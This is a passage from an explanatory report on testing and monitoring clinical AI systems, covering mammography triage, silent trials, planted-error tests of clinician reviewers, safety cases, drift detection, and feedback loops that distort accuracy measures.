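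Clearing the low-risk examinations saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the radiologists use the time. They might shorten the wait for women who already have symptoms.

### Interval cancers and later rounds

AITIC's paired design makes it efficient but leaves the main safety question open. Radiologists read all 19,917 cleared examinations as part of the standard strategy and found the 11 cancers in time, so nobody knows how far those cancers would have progressed if the women had gone home with a normal result. The researchers also cannot compare interval cancers between the strategies, because a cancer that either strategy found could no longer appear later as an interval cancer. To make that comparison, they would need to assign women to the strategies at random and leave the cleared examinations in one group unread.

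Data from later screening rounds are also needed to show whether the extra cancers were worth finding. AITIC's AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. In MASAI, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, at screening or in the two years afterwards. If the extra 65 were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds. If it doesn't, some women may have been treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

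If the same software clears a woman at every screening round, it may overlook the same slow-growing cancer each time. With ordinary double reading, different radiologists may read her next examination and could notice a cancer that the first two missed. A screening programme could limit the risk of repeated misses by requiring a radiologist to read each woman's examination at least every second round, whatever the software's score.

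## Testing the system and its reviewers before launch

An accurate model and a qualified reviewer can still let many errors through. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its referral rule sends 80 of them to a clinician, who catches 60. The clinician has caught 75% of the referred errors, but only 60% of all the errors, because nobody reviewed the 20 that were not referred. Before launch, a hospital can use a silent trial to find out which errors the system makes and which of those it refers, and a planted-error test to find out how many of the referred errors its reviewers would catch.

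### Running a silent trial

External validation shows whether a fixed model works on patients from elsewhere. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients while the hospital hides its outputs from the staff treating them. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial also shows whether the model's inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make it impractical to use.

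The hospital starts by connecting a fixed version of the system to live data. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto runs silent trials on the same computer systems that will later deliver predictions to staff. Testing only on old records can hide delays in the data. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 but enters it at 10:20, a test that goes by the time of measurement gives the model the reading 20 minutes before it was available.

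In a silent trial, the system's outputs must stay hidden from both the treating staff and the people who decide the correct answers. Live alerts can prompt antibiotic orders, which some definitions count as evidence of sepsis. A silent trial avoids this bias because the treating staff don't see the scores. The hospital also needs a rule for what the trial team should do if it notices a patient in danger. The team should record any warning it gives the ward, because the warning may change the patient's outcome.

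Next, the hospital needs a reference standard, meaning the diagnosis or outcome it will treat as correct. *The silent trial* describes a model that used ultrasound images to identify kidneys swollen by a blockage. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. A model could therefore score well by predicting what surgeons do, including their mistakes.

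For a sepsis score, two doctors could review the records of every flagged patient and a random sample of the others. If they reviewed only flagged patients, they would find the false alarms but none of the missed cases. Suppose the system leaves 856 patients unflagged, and the doctors find two cases of sepsis in a random 100 of them. That suggests about 17 missed cases in total, though the true number could range from about 5 to 60.

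*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against a diagnosis established in the clinic, and few looked closely at how people would use the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports large differences in how researchers run these trials. CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is developing guidance. Its founding commentary, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), identifies a lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap.

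The team then looks for the cause of each failure. The kidney model had an AUROC of 0.90 on old data but only 0.50 in its silent trial, which is no better than chance. After the researchers found and corrected the causes, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. A hospital that makes such a correction should test it on new patients, because a fix will look good on the errors it was designed to correct.

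Finally, the hospital decides whether the results meet its entry criteria, which it should write down before the trial starts. At the Toronto hospital, the clinical team makes this decision and chooses the alert threshold. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with ten months of data. One threshold produces 72 alerts, of which 39 are correct, and catches 19% of cases. A lower one produces 494 alerts, of which 154 are correct, and catches 75%. The lower threshold is useful only if staff can respond to about 49 alerts a month.

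### How long the trial should last

The length of a silent trial depends mainly on how common the condition is. If s is the expected sensitivity, a margin of error m requires roughly this many patients with the condition:

Number of cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ m²

Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points requires 92 sepsis cases. If 4% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs about 2,300 patients. The invented hospital from earlier admits 1,000 patients every ten days, so this would take 23 days. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many patients, which would take about three months.

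The prediction window lengthens the trial further. A trial of a model that predicts death within six months needs another six months of follow-up after the last patient enrolls. Separate estimates for children, pregnant patients or night shifts also take longer, because each group needs enough cases.

### A silent trial on 63,083 chest X-rays

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a silent trial of the commercial tool Annalise CXR Enterprise at five NHS hospital sites to see whether radiologists could safely give normal X-rays a lower priority. Over 12 months, the tool sorted 63,083 adult X-rays into normal and abnormal.

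The tool's sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. The rounded counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Radiologist's report abnormal | Radiologist's report normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool says abnormal | 28,900 | 21,800 | 50,661 |
| Tool says normal | 750 | 11,700 | 12,422 |

The tool flagged 80% of the films as abnormal, including nearly two-thirds of those that radiologists had reported as normal. Flagging so many films limits the time it can save. Both the tool and the radiologist classed 18.5% of films as normal, so hospitals could move almost a fifth of all films down the queue.

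The most important films are the roughly 750 that the tool labelled normal but whose radiologists' reports were classed as abnormal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that many were not the tool's mistakes. The software that classed the written reports had mislabelled 412 of them. If all 412 were in this group, about 340 real disagreements remained. The experts judged 31 of these to be clinically significant misses, mostly of subtle or overlapping lesions.

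Without the expert review, the tool would have appeared to miss more than twice as many abnormal films as it actually did. A hospital that uses software to label its reference standard therefore needs people to check a sample of those labels, including some that agree with the tool.

Storey and colleagues estimate the rate of clinically significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 films. But that total includes 50,661 films that the tool classified as abnormal, which a radiologist would still read. Among the 12,422 films it classified as normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. With only 31 misses, the true rate for these films could plausibly be between 0.17% and 0.35%.

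Even this range may be too low, because the experts reviewed only disagreements. If the tool and the radiologist both missed a tumour, the film counted as correctly normal. The hospital would need to include those shared misses to know how many patients with disease would go home with a normal result.

### What hidden outputs cannot show

A silent trial can't measure how staff will respond to the system. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent use can reveal technical problems and suggest benefits, but it can't directly show that the software reduces pathologists' workload.

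In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, software flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the research, reports that the flagging sped up radiologists' reports but not the diagnosis of lung cancer. The trial included 93,326 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged, so patients whose X-rays were read sooner may have waited longer for the next step.

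Agents are harder to test silently because each action can change what happens next. If an agent proposes a blood test that nobody orders, the team never learns what the agent would have done with the result. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends silent evaluation, then tests with users, and then a small pilot in which a person approves the agent's actions, the agent has limited permissions, and staff have a tested fallback. The hospital should consider testing again whenever the model, its instructions, its information sources, or its permissions change.

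### Planting errors to test reviewers

A planted-error test measures the catch rate with the hospital's own staff, screens and time limits.

The silent trial's failure analysis is a good source of realistic errors to plant in the test. If half of the failures were omissions, about half of the planted errors should be omissions. The team should also add some dangerous errors from the hazard analysis, even if they have never occurred, such as an antibiotic order prepared after the allergy list failed to load. A clinician who is not taking part in the test should check that a careful reviewer could detect each error from the information available.

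Planted errors should be rare, so that reviewers don't become suspicious, but this makes the test expensive. With errors in 2% of cases, 40 planted errors require 2,000 cases. At six minutes each, the reviews take 200 hours. Planting errors in 10% of cases would cut this to 40 hours, but the catch rate would probably be less realistic. (The opposite applies when testing the software alone. A fixed model doesn't become suspicious, so its test set can contain as many difficult cases as the testers like.)

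Reviewers should know that the hospital tests them by adding errors to some outputs, but not which outputs it has altered. An altered output needs the same layout, style and timestamps as a real one. The team can also show each case with the error to some reviewers and without it to others. If both groups reject the output equally often, they are probably reacting to something else in the case.

To protect patients, the hospital should never plant an error in the record of someone it is currently treating. Before launch, it can run the test in a copy of the record system that contains past cases and has no connection to the pharmacy. During a pilot, it can add invented patients to the real queue, but it must automatically block any orders for them and have someone on duty who knows which patients are invented. That person can step in if a reviewer phones the ward or starts looking for the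 patient. Soon after the test, the hospital should tell reviewers which errors they missed so that they can learn from them.

The team needs to count how often reviewers override correct outputs as well as how often they catch altered ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. The unaltered outputs should come from cases in which independent clinicians have confirmed that the system was right, so that the team can count overrides of them as wrong. The people scoring the reviewers' decisions shouldn't know which outputs were altered, and they should count a catch only if the reviewer's final decision corrected the error.

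### What 30 catches out of 40 can prove

Suppose eight reviewers each check 250 cases, five of which contain a planted error. Together they catch 30 of the 40 errors, so the catch rate is 75%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how uncertain this is. With p = 0.75, n = 40 and z = 1.96:

Centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.728

Half-width = z × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.130

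The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the reviewers may miss as few as one error in seven or as many as two in five. If they had caught 120 of 160 errors, the interval would be 68% to 81%.

The calculation assumes that the 40 results are independent, but a careless reviewer may miss all five of the errors they are given. If results from the same reviewer have a slight correlation of 0.1, the 40 errors provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 57% and 87%. Testing many reviewers with a few errors each is therefore better than testing two reviewers with 20 each.

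Results for the most serious errors are even less certain. If ten of the 40 errors could have killed a patient and reviewers caught six of those ten, the interval for the catch rate is 31% to 83%. A hospital that relies on reviewers to stop fatal errors needs either many more such errors in the test or a hard limit that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

The other 1,960 outputs were correct. Suppose the reviewers changed 39 of these to something wrong, for a wrong-override rate of 2.0%. Using the earlier formula, the break-even point is:

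0.020 ÷ (0.75 + 0.020) = 2.6%

If the system's error rate in the silent trial was 5%, review would reduce the number of errors, but at 1% these reviewers would add more errors than they removed. In that case, the hospital would have to show that the errors the reviewers catch are more serious than the ones they cause, or redesign the review.

### Why one session may not predict the sixth month

Reviewers in a test have usually just completed their training and may never have used the system before. After several months of use, some will trust it too much, some will ignore it and some will have learned when it tends to be wrong. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

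They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented results from the same month of a trial:

| Clinician's previous use of the system | Uses it now? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 80% |
| None | Yes | 88% |
| Three months | Yes | 84% |
| Three months | No | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain when clinicians first use the system, here 88 − 80 = 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change as they get used to it, here 84 − 88 = −4 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, here 4 points, and compares clinicians who always use the system with those who never do. Testers who ran only a single session would therefore measure twice the lasting benefit. The skilling effect is the change in unaided performance after a period of use, here 77 − 80 = −3 points.

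Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some clinicians to use the system throughout and others never to use it. A third group starts using it at different times, and a fourth stops at different times. In any month, researchers can find the immediate effect by comparing new users with clinicians who have never used the system, and the habituation effect by comparing new users with long-term users. Clinicians who have just stopped using it show the skilling effect.

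Many trials instead have the same clinicians work with and without assistance, and randomly choose which cases are assisted. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results, because what clinicians learn from the assisted cases affects how they handle the others. Their own design needs more participants than a simple two-group comparison if researchers only want the global effect, and it assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial.

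Few hospitals have enough reviewers for such a trial. The others can repeat the planted-error test during a pilot, but 40 errors are too few to detect a moderate decline. A hospital would need about 150 planted errors each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%. A good result from one session is therefore a reason to begin a pilot, but the hospital should keep checking reviewers after launch.

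### The rule of three

A test that finds no errors limits how high the error rate is likely to be, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Let p be the true error rate. The chance that a single case has no error is 1 − p, so the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

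Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, which is called the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 error-free cases and 0.1% after 3,000. For a hospital that handles 20,000 cases a year, these bounds correspond to 200 and 20 errors a year. A single error in the test raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, or almost 1.6% for 300 cases.

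Only cases in which the error could have happened count towards n. If one patient in 12 is allergic to an antibiotic, 3,000 error-free cases include about 250 tests of the allergy check. The upper bound on that check's error rate is therefore 1.2%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 tests would give.

The bound also depends on what fraction of errors the hospital's checks detect. If they detect only a fraction d, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For example, if the checks detect 75% of errors, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1.3%.

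The rule could also put an upper bound on the shared misses in Storey's trial. Suppose experts reread 300 of the 11,700 films that both the tool and the radiologist had called normal, and found no disease. Up to 1% of the films, or 117, could still be abnormal, almost four times the published count of 31 misses. To lower the bound to about 12, the experts would have to reread 3,000 films and still find no disease.

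The bound no longer holds after a distribution shift, because the formula assumes that future cases come from the same population and have the same chance of error. Suppose a system makes no errors in 3,000 adults, and the hospital then starts using it for children too, who make up 10% of new patients. If it is wrong about 5% of the children, those errors alone bring its overall error rate to 0.5%, five times the bound. A new software version or laboratory machine can have the same effect, and no number of earlier error-free cases can rule that out.

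### Putting the evidence into a safety case

After these tests, a hospital must still judge whether the results justify its intended use of the system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) define a safety case as evidence plus a clear argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The writer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The writer also states the assumptions that must remain true for the argument to hold.

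For the invented sepsis software, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to prepare antibiotic orders for a doctor to sign on two surgical wards. Part of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The score finds enough of the sepsis cases | In a silent trial it flagged 57 of 92 cases (62%, interval 52–71%) | Few patients were over 85, and staff never saw the score |
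| Doctors catch most unsafe orders | They caught 30 of 40 planted errors (interval 60–86%) | The test took place before doctors were used to the system |
| The software prepares no order for a patient with a recorded allergy | No failures in 300 test records with an allergy (upper bound 1%) | An update to the record system could break the check |
| Staff can work safely without the software | A night team switched it off and used NEWS2 for four hours | Only one team took part |

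Writing down the doubts lets the hospital decide what to do about each one. It could exclude patients over 85, repeat the planted-error test after three months and rerun the allergy test after every update. If a doubt is too serious to manage this way, the hospital should narrow the main claim, for example to cover only displaying the score.

Paterson and colleagues describe a method from the University of York for building the part of the case that concerns the learned component. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and has six stages:

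1. Define the component's role, its setting and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the whole system into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the training and test data are suitable for those requirements.
4. Record and justify how the developers trained and chose the model.
5. Verify the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Show that the model still meets the requirements when it is part of the real system, and plan how to monitor it.

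Each stage produces evidence for the safety case, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. The hazard analysis of the AI Clinician used this method. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were especially difficult there because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment.

AMLAS has limits that matter for clinical use. Its designers intended it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and say it needs further work for reinforcement learning. Their paper doesn't primarily address generative models such as chatbots. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so a team could complete all six stages without testing any reviewers. Paterson and colleagues say teams must combine it with guidance on the wider system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025),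 also from York, covers the whole system and considers ethical issues such as privacy alongside safety.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS for health care. It warns that a model with excellent average results can still be unsafe, for example if its data include too few cases of a rare disease. It also calls for teams to consider safety requirements for human factors, including automation bias. Setting a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch would be one way to make such a requirement measurable.

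In England, the standard DCB0129 sets out how manufacturers of health software should manage its clinical risks, and DCB0160 does the same for organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both published in 2018. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to manage risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents up to date and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital needs its own safety case under DCB0160 because the manufacturer can't know how the hospital's wards will use the product. Silent trials can supply part of the evidence for this safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used the results of one to prepare its DCB0160 safety case.

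NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. Its focus groups also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. A hospital could fully comply with the current standards without running a planted-error test.

English NHS organisations often use digital health technologies without documented safety assurance. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a survey that found 14,848 of these technologies in use at the organisations surveyed. Of these, 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% had full assurance. The organisations that responded averaged about one full-time clinical safety officer each, and the officers typically had other duties too.

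## Monitoring the system after launch

The evidence in a safety case can go out of date soon after launch, as patients, equipment and reviewers' habits change. Monitoring can reveal these changes, but it protects patients only if someone acts on the results.

### Four things to watch

Some problems show up within minutes and others take years, so a hospital needs several kinds of monitoring. The table gives examples for the hypothetical sepsis software.

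| What to watch | Example | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no allergy list, age of the last blood result | Minutes to days | A change in what the same readings mean |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | Days | Wrong scores that leave the number of alerts unchanged |
| Reviewer behaviour | Share of orders rejected, time spent on each | Weeks | Whether the reviewers were right |
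| Patient outcomes | Missed sepsis, allergic reactions, deaths | Weeks to months, or years in cancer screening | Whether the system caused the change |

Waiting for outcomes delays the detection of changes. In a simulation in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that needed the correct answers found a real change after 1,300 cases when those answers arrived immediately, and after 2,300 cases when they arrived 1,000 cases late. The delay did not slow the detection of changes in the inputs.

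Monitoring inputs can't replace checking outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which is about credit and fraud, cites a general limit on what software can detect without correct answers. It can detect changes in P(X), the mix of cases, but not concept shift, a change in how cases relate to outcomes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example in which a model's positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70% while no input monitor gave a reliable signal.

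Detailed logs can reveal faults that nobody at the bedside would notice. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe MedLog, a standard format for recording the model version, inputs and output each time a model runs, with outcomes and feedback added later. They used it at an intensive care unit in Bern to monitor BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was under two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model seemed to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign that doctors weren't worried. Its developers had looked for this problem before launch and found only a minor effect, but their analysis had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing. A monitor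 that tracked the age of each result could warn staff about such patients immediately.

For outputs, a common tool is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small pieces of evidence until they cross a limit. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used one to follow two commercial chest X-ray tools in a simulated deployment. The chart starts at zero and updates after every case:

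New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + weight)

To detect a doubling of the odds of an alert, the method adds ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)] to a running total for each patient with an alert and subtracts ln(1 + p) for each patient without one, where p is the expected chance of an alert. The invented sepsis software flags 14.4% of patients, so the total rises by 0.56 with each alert and falls by 0.13 for each patient without one. While the alert rate is normal, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the odds double, it rises by about 0.04 per patient on average and reaches the alarm limit of 6 after roughly 150 patients, or a day and a half at this hospital. Luis and colleagues adjusted p for age and sex, so that a run of older patients would not by itself trigger the alarm.

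An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model has deteriorated. In Bern, the difference in BEACON's accuracy between men and women briefly exceeded the limit on its monitoring chart in February 2026. Noori and colleagues think this was probably due to the small number of patients in each 18-day period.

### The Toronto method

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a way to detect data shifts without waiting for outcomes. They used records from 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks and updated the estimate daily. The study was a retrospective simulation, so no clinician saw the predictions.

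The method has three steps:

1. **Summarise each patient.** The model has 91 inputs, which are hard to compare all at once. The researchers used the model's own output as a summary, so a change counts only if it affects the predictions.
2. **Compare two groups.** Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far the outputs for recent patients differ from those for earlier ones.
3. **Repeat the comparison every day.** Each comparison uses the latest 14 days, because the average stay was just under two weeks.

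To calculate the MMD, software gives each pair of patients a similarity that is high when their outputs are close. Then:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If nothing has changed, the three averages are almost equal and cancel out, as in 0.80 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.79 = 0. If the recent outputs have shifted, patients resemble their own group more than the other, as in 0.80 + 0.76 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.16. Reviewers can check whether 0.16 could be due to chance by shuffling patients between the groups many times and counting how often the result is at least that large.

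| Change | Did the method detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from academic to community hospitals | No |
| A more sensitive troponin test, for heart damage, at two hospitals | No |
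| Changes in how often one hospital ordered BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes |
| The COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown | Yes |

The pandemic result shows why the length of the window matters. A comparison that covers many months can hide a few weeks of unusual patients. A shorter window would reveal them but would contain fewer patients, so chance would affect the result more.

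The losses in accuracy varied by disease group. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP change also reduced it by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer change reduced it by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. Some of these groups were small. The study's reported margins come from training the model five times with different random starting points, so they don't show how much the results would vary with different patients. Even so, a hospital that tracked only the overall AUROC could easily have missed losses of this size in a small group.

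The researchers then retrained the model whenever the method detected a shift, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the model unchanged. Using the most recent 60 days of data gave the best results, while longer periods caused overfitting and "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it learned earlier. The paper reports that retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. The size of this gain is hard to believe, more so than its direction, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance.

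### When the inputs change but the harm does not

A small shift in a model's input data can be dangerous even when a larger one is harmless. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts whether an adult with type 1 diabetes will have low blood glucose within the next hour. The model uses data from a continuous glucose monitor, a worn sensor that takes a reading every five minutes. The researchers selected or altered test data to imitate changes in patients and sensors. They measured the shift in inputs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

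| Change | Shift in inputs | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with very variable glucose | 0.042 | Sensitivity rose and AUROC stayed about the same |
| Every reading 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | Sensitivity fell significantly and AUROC barely changed |
| Random errors of about 5% in each reading | 0.144 | AUROC fell and false alarms rose sharply |

An alarm set at 0.03 would go off for the patients with variable glucose, whom the model handled well, but not for the faulty sensor that made the model miss dangerous lows. The AUROC would not reveal that fault either. If every reading is 20 too high, patients mostly keep their order of risk, which is all the AUROC measures, but fewer cross the fixed threshold for a warning. Monitoring should therefore include sensitivity at the threshold the hospital uses.

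The random errors hardly changed the overall spread of readings, but they greatly distorted the rate of change, which the model relies on. If a patient's glucose is steady at 100, for example, two readings five minutes apart could be 105 and 95, which looks like a rapid fall. A hospital should monitor both the readings and the quantities that the model calculates from them.

Leung and colleagues simulated one change at a time with an older sensor, but real changes often overlap. Hospitals can at least prepare for changes they know about. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found that a major source of shift in a Boston hospital's records was the switch to a new version of the international diagnosis codes, a date the hospital would have known well in advance. The switch was associated with worse predictions of death.

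### When an alert changes the outcome

When doctors act on a correct alert and prevent the predicted harm, the alert can look like a false alarm. Suppose a model predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without early treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would go into shock. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, which prevents 20 of the 40 cases.

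| | Before doctors used the alerts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Total cases of shock | 58 | 38 |

Both accuracy measures are much worse now because the system prevented 20 cases of shock. A committee that looked only at accuracy might switch the system off.

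Retraining could also undo the benefit. In the new records, patients with these readings have a 20% risk of shock because doctors treated them early, and the records don't show what would have happened without treatment. If the hospital's threshold is 30%, the retrained model will stop flagging such patients, doctors will stop treating them early, and cases of shock will rise again.

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this a negative feedback loop. They also describe a positive one, in which a prediction is self-fulfilling. In their example, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on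 such deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance, even if better ECMO could now save some of them.

Alerts can also change a model's inputs. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently. If the alarms prompted the tests, they also changed the data BEACON used for its next predictions.

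### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients without any loss of accuracy. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

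Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups, even though 20 more patients have died.

How to interpret a change in AUROC therefore depends on how the hospital treated patients before launch. A rising AUROC is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good outlook. A falling AUROC is a sign of benefit if the hospital used to give no early treatment and now treats patients at high risk of shock.

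Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that stable calibration isn't necessarily a good sign. If a model's predicted risks match the actual risks both before and after launch, then either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes.

These proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, the same mix of patients before and after launch, and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. Most hospitals have more complicated policies, so they can't infer benefit or harm from the AUROC alone. They need to record the treatment that followed each prediction and compare patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which some teams use the model and others do not. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is easier, but any other change in care during that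 time could affect the result.

The problem mainly affects models that predict future events, because a prediction can influence what happens next. A model's output can't change whether an existing X-ray shows a tumour, but it can affect whether anyone looks for one.

### What a falling override rate means

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites rates between 49% and 96% for drug safety alerts. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports a fall from 87.64% to 33.29% after its researchers introduced a new confidence score, and treats this as an improvement. It might be one, but the rate would also fall if reviewers stopped checking.

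Using the terms from the earlier formula for review, where e is the system's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate:

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Two very different changes can give the same result:

| | At launch | Better model | Less attentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong-override rate | 2% | 2% | 1.4% |
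| Override rate | 7.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| System errors accepted per 1,000 outputs | 40 | 16 | 70 |

In a random audit, independent clinicians measure the system's error rate by judging a sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. In 200 outputs, they would find about eight errors if the model had improved and 20 if it hadn't. Repeating the planted-error test measures the reviewers' catch rate. They would catch about 24 of 40 planted errors if they were as careful as before, and about 12 if their attention had slipped. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the change in the catch rate between tests is more informative than the rate itself.

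Two recent studies show why monitoring agreement alone isn't enough. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject an X-ray tool's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement rose at one trust and stayed stable at the other. The researchers suggest that the rise reflected growing automation bias, but the readers may also have learned when the tools were right. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten auditors rated mental health notes before and after they could see an AI system's ratings. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual changes ranged from −35% to +35%. The largest changes were on items where auditors almost always agreed with the AI. Without an independent standard, McLeod and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors had become more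 accurate or more deferential.

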